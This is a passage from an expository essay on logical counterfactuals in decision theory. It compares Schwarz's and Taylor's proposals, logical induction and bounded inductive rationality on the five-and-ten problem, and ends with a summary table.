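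Schwarz gives an example in which supposing a different choice can change whether the agent exists. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so the theory tells him to have children. A commenter objected that the story has no consistent beginning if every generation is certain to make the same choice for the same reason. Schwarz replied that his example doesn't require certainty. A supporter of the theory may accept its advice, but the example shows that someone has to decide how much of the world should change with the agent's output.

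Schwarz suggests supposing instead, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Some possible agents take the five, so this supposition contradicts nothing in mathematics.

### Different source code

Jessica Taylor develops a similar idea in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. She imagines a robot that learns its own source code, takes action X, and later runs the code to check that it returns X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken Y. But to imagine the same code returning Y, it has to imagine a logically incoherent world.

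One of her alternatives is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know which action it will take, and it can use ordinary logical conditionals to work out what must follow from each. Once it knows that it took X, every conditional beginning "if I took Y" is trivially true, because it didn't take Y.

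Taylor used to hold this view but came to see two problems with it. An agent with more computing power may already know what a slower agent will do, so it can't use the slower agent's conditionals to judge whether the choice is good. And if an agent becomes sure of its action before acting, a spurious proof can mislead it.

She now prefers *policy-dependent source code*. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. One piece of code can't produce two different policies. So if the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and different code, which it would have seen when it looked. She thinks the mistake is to assume that what the robot sees can depend only on its earlier actions.

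Suppose an agent with code A has somehow proved that A returns 5. On Taylor's view, it can still value the ten correctly:

1. It supposes that it takes the ten.
2. Since A returns 5, it infers that in this case it would have other code, B, which returns 10.
3. U pays whatever the agent's code returns, so in this case it pays 10.
4. The spurious statement "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is still provable, but it doesn't apply, because the agent is supposing that its code is B.

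The agent therefore prefers the ten and takes it, so a system that proves only truths could not have proved that the agent would take the five. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any option it proves it won't take.

Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar question, "What if I made my decisions using a different decision function?" In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the agent's actual function, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor expecting a choice that function doesn't make. Taylor avoids this by supposing that the agent always had the other code, so the predictor would have studied that code instead.

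This requires a different past, much as Dorr's account of counterfactuals does. When a commenter asked how the programmers would have come to write B, Taylor replied that something earlier would have been different, such as the initial conditions, the laws of physics or a random event. The commenter objected that the most plausible world in which the agent takes the worse option might be very unlike ours. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that the left path yields 10 and the right path yields 5. A version of it that went right despite this experience might come from a world where such choices are rare and the right path usually yields 100. If the agent estimated the right path's value by imagining that world, it would go right and get 5.

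This is close to the mistake of the agent that expected to be insane if it went right, because only a cosmic ray could send it there. In both cases, the agent infers an unusual cause from an action, then lets other features of that cause affect the value it assigns to the action. Taylor answers that imagining a perfect maximiser choosing the worse path is even stranger than imagining that the agent isn't a perfect maximiser. That seems right, but the less strange assumption may not give a better estimate of the path's value.

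A natural repair is to make B exactly like A except for an added line that makes it take the other option, which would keep the rest of the world nearly the same. But Taylor calls such special cases "stupid" and notes that the troll at the bridge might punish them. She admits that her theory isn't fully worked out, but prefers it because logical incoherence is no obstacle to completing it, whereas a theory of counterlogicals has to overcome that obstacle from the start.

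### Choosing before the proof is finished

Another approach, which the commenter on Taylor's post suggests, is to treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them by division. Schwarz likewise notes that many philosophers deny that a credence conditional on something with probability 0 must be undefined. An agent could then be certain that it won't take the five and also certain that it gets five dollars if it does. The commenter claims that this can solve both the banknote problem and Troll Bridge. But the approach only allows the agent to have the right conditional credence, and the agent still needs a reason to adopt that credence over others.

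An agent that hasn't yet proved what it will do doesn't need such credences, because it can give each option a probability above 0. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, since it gives probability 1 to every logical truth straight away. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Taylor and Soares, published a theory called *logical induction* that does allow it. A logical inductor sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical sentences, and a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover gradually settles some of the sentences. The prices must be good enough that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A logical inductor can therefore learn patterns in what is provable long before it finds each proof.

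A logical inductor can also have credences about its own output. For the box that always flashes the light opposite to the one predicted, neither 0 nor 1 is a correct prediction. Garrabrant and his colleagues considered similar sentences, one for each day, each true if and only if its own price that day is below a chosen value. If that value is one half, the prices approach one half over time.

Suppose the inductor assigns credence 0.9 to "A() = 10" and 0.1 to "A() = 5". It has proved from U's text that if A() is 5, U() is 5. Its credence that A() and U() are both 5 is therefore 0.1, so its credence in getting five dollars, conditional on taking the five, is 0.1/0.1 = 1. It values the five at 5 and the ten at 10 without assuming anything it has disproved.

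Small pricing errors can badly mislead an agent about an option it rarely takes. Suppose that "A() = 10" has a price of 0.001 and that "A() = 10 and U() = 0" also has a price of 0.001, when it should be 0. Conditional on taking the ten, the agent is then certain that it will get nothing, so it takes the five and never discovers the mistake. A logical inductor's errors shrink over time, but nothing guarantees that they shrink faster than the price of an option the agent avoids. This is how the rich trader in Garrabrant's example can keep misleading an agent that doesn't explore.

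### Testing promises

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different standard in 2023, which they call bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Roughly, the agent must meet two conditions:

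- *No overestimation:* in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- *Testing:* if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps trying what it recommends, and may dismiss it only if the rewards fall short of the promises.

Suppose the agent has been taking the five and estimating a reward of 5. One hypothesis is that taking the ten will earn it 10. The agent must test this hypothesis repeatedly, and it gets 10 every time. It therefore has no grounds for dismissing the hypothesis, and must eventually raise its own estimate to at least 10. Because its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must then take the ten in all but a vanishing proportion of rounds.

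A hypothesis can't steer the agent away from the ten by predicting that the ten pays nothing. Hypotheses compete by predicting high rewards for the options they recommend, and the agent tests those predictions by taking the recommended option. In Garrabrant's market, by contrast, a trader could keep the ten's estimated value low with bets that the market always cancelled.

The theory also gives clear advice when it is hard to say what the agent would have got from the option it didn't take. Suppose one option always gives 6, while the other contains 10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to refuse it and nothing otherwise. Whenever the agent takes the 6, it can see 10 in the other option, but whenever it takes the other option, it gets nothing. Any hypothesis that recommends the second option and promises more than 6 fails its tests, so the agent learns to take the 6 without having to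 decide whether it would have got the 10.

This method's guarantees apply to an endless series of rounds, so it offers little guidance on a choice the agent makes only once. To test a disastrous option, the agent must also actually take it and cause the disaster. A causal decision theorist will object too when a predictor can foresee the tests. In a repeated Newcomb problem, such a predictor would fill the opaque box whenever the agent was about to test taking it alone. The agent would then learn to take only the opaque box, even though its choice never affects what the box contains.

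### The five dollars under each proposal

The table compares the proposals for an agent that will in fact take the ten.

| Proposal | What the agent supposes | What it predicts for the five | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard counterfactuals | Its program returns "five", against mathematics | Every amount | How to value the five at all |
| Impossible worlds, with or without layers | The same, in a world where some mathematics or logic fails | Whatever the model assigns | Which worlds are closest and which inferences hold there |
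| Functional decision theory | Its procedure returns "five", and whatever depends on the output changes | $5, if the graph is right | How to find the graph |
| Counterfactual nonrealism | It takes the five, while this is still an open question | $5 before it proves its choice, anything afterwards | How to compare options after the proof |
| Policy-dependent source code | It has always had other code, which returns "five" | $5, if the payments stay the same | What else would have been different |
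| Basic conditional credences | It takes the five, even if this has probability 0 | $5, if it has the right credence | Where that credence comes from |
| Logical induction | It takes the five, before it has proved otherwise | $5, if its prices are accurate enough | How to keep estimates accurate for options it rarely takes |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Nothing contrary to fact, since it tries the five in some rounds | $5, if it has tested it | What to do in a single choice |

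An agent that chooses only once and has already finished the proof can't rely on uncertainty about its output or on a record of earlier tests. Functional decision theory, policy-dependent source code and basic conditional credences can still give the five a value of $5, but they need information that the proof doesn't supply. The agent needs to know that U pays whatever the agent takes, and that this would still be true if it took the other bill. In the banknote problem, this assumption seems too obvious to mention, given U's text. When a predictor has also read the agent's code, people disagree about what should stay the same if the agent chose differently.
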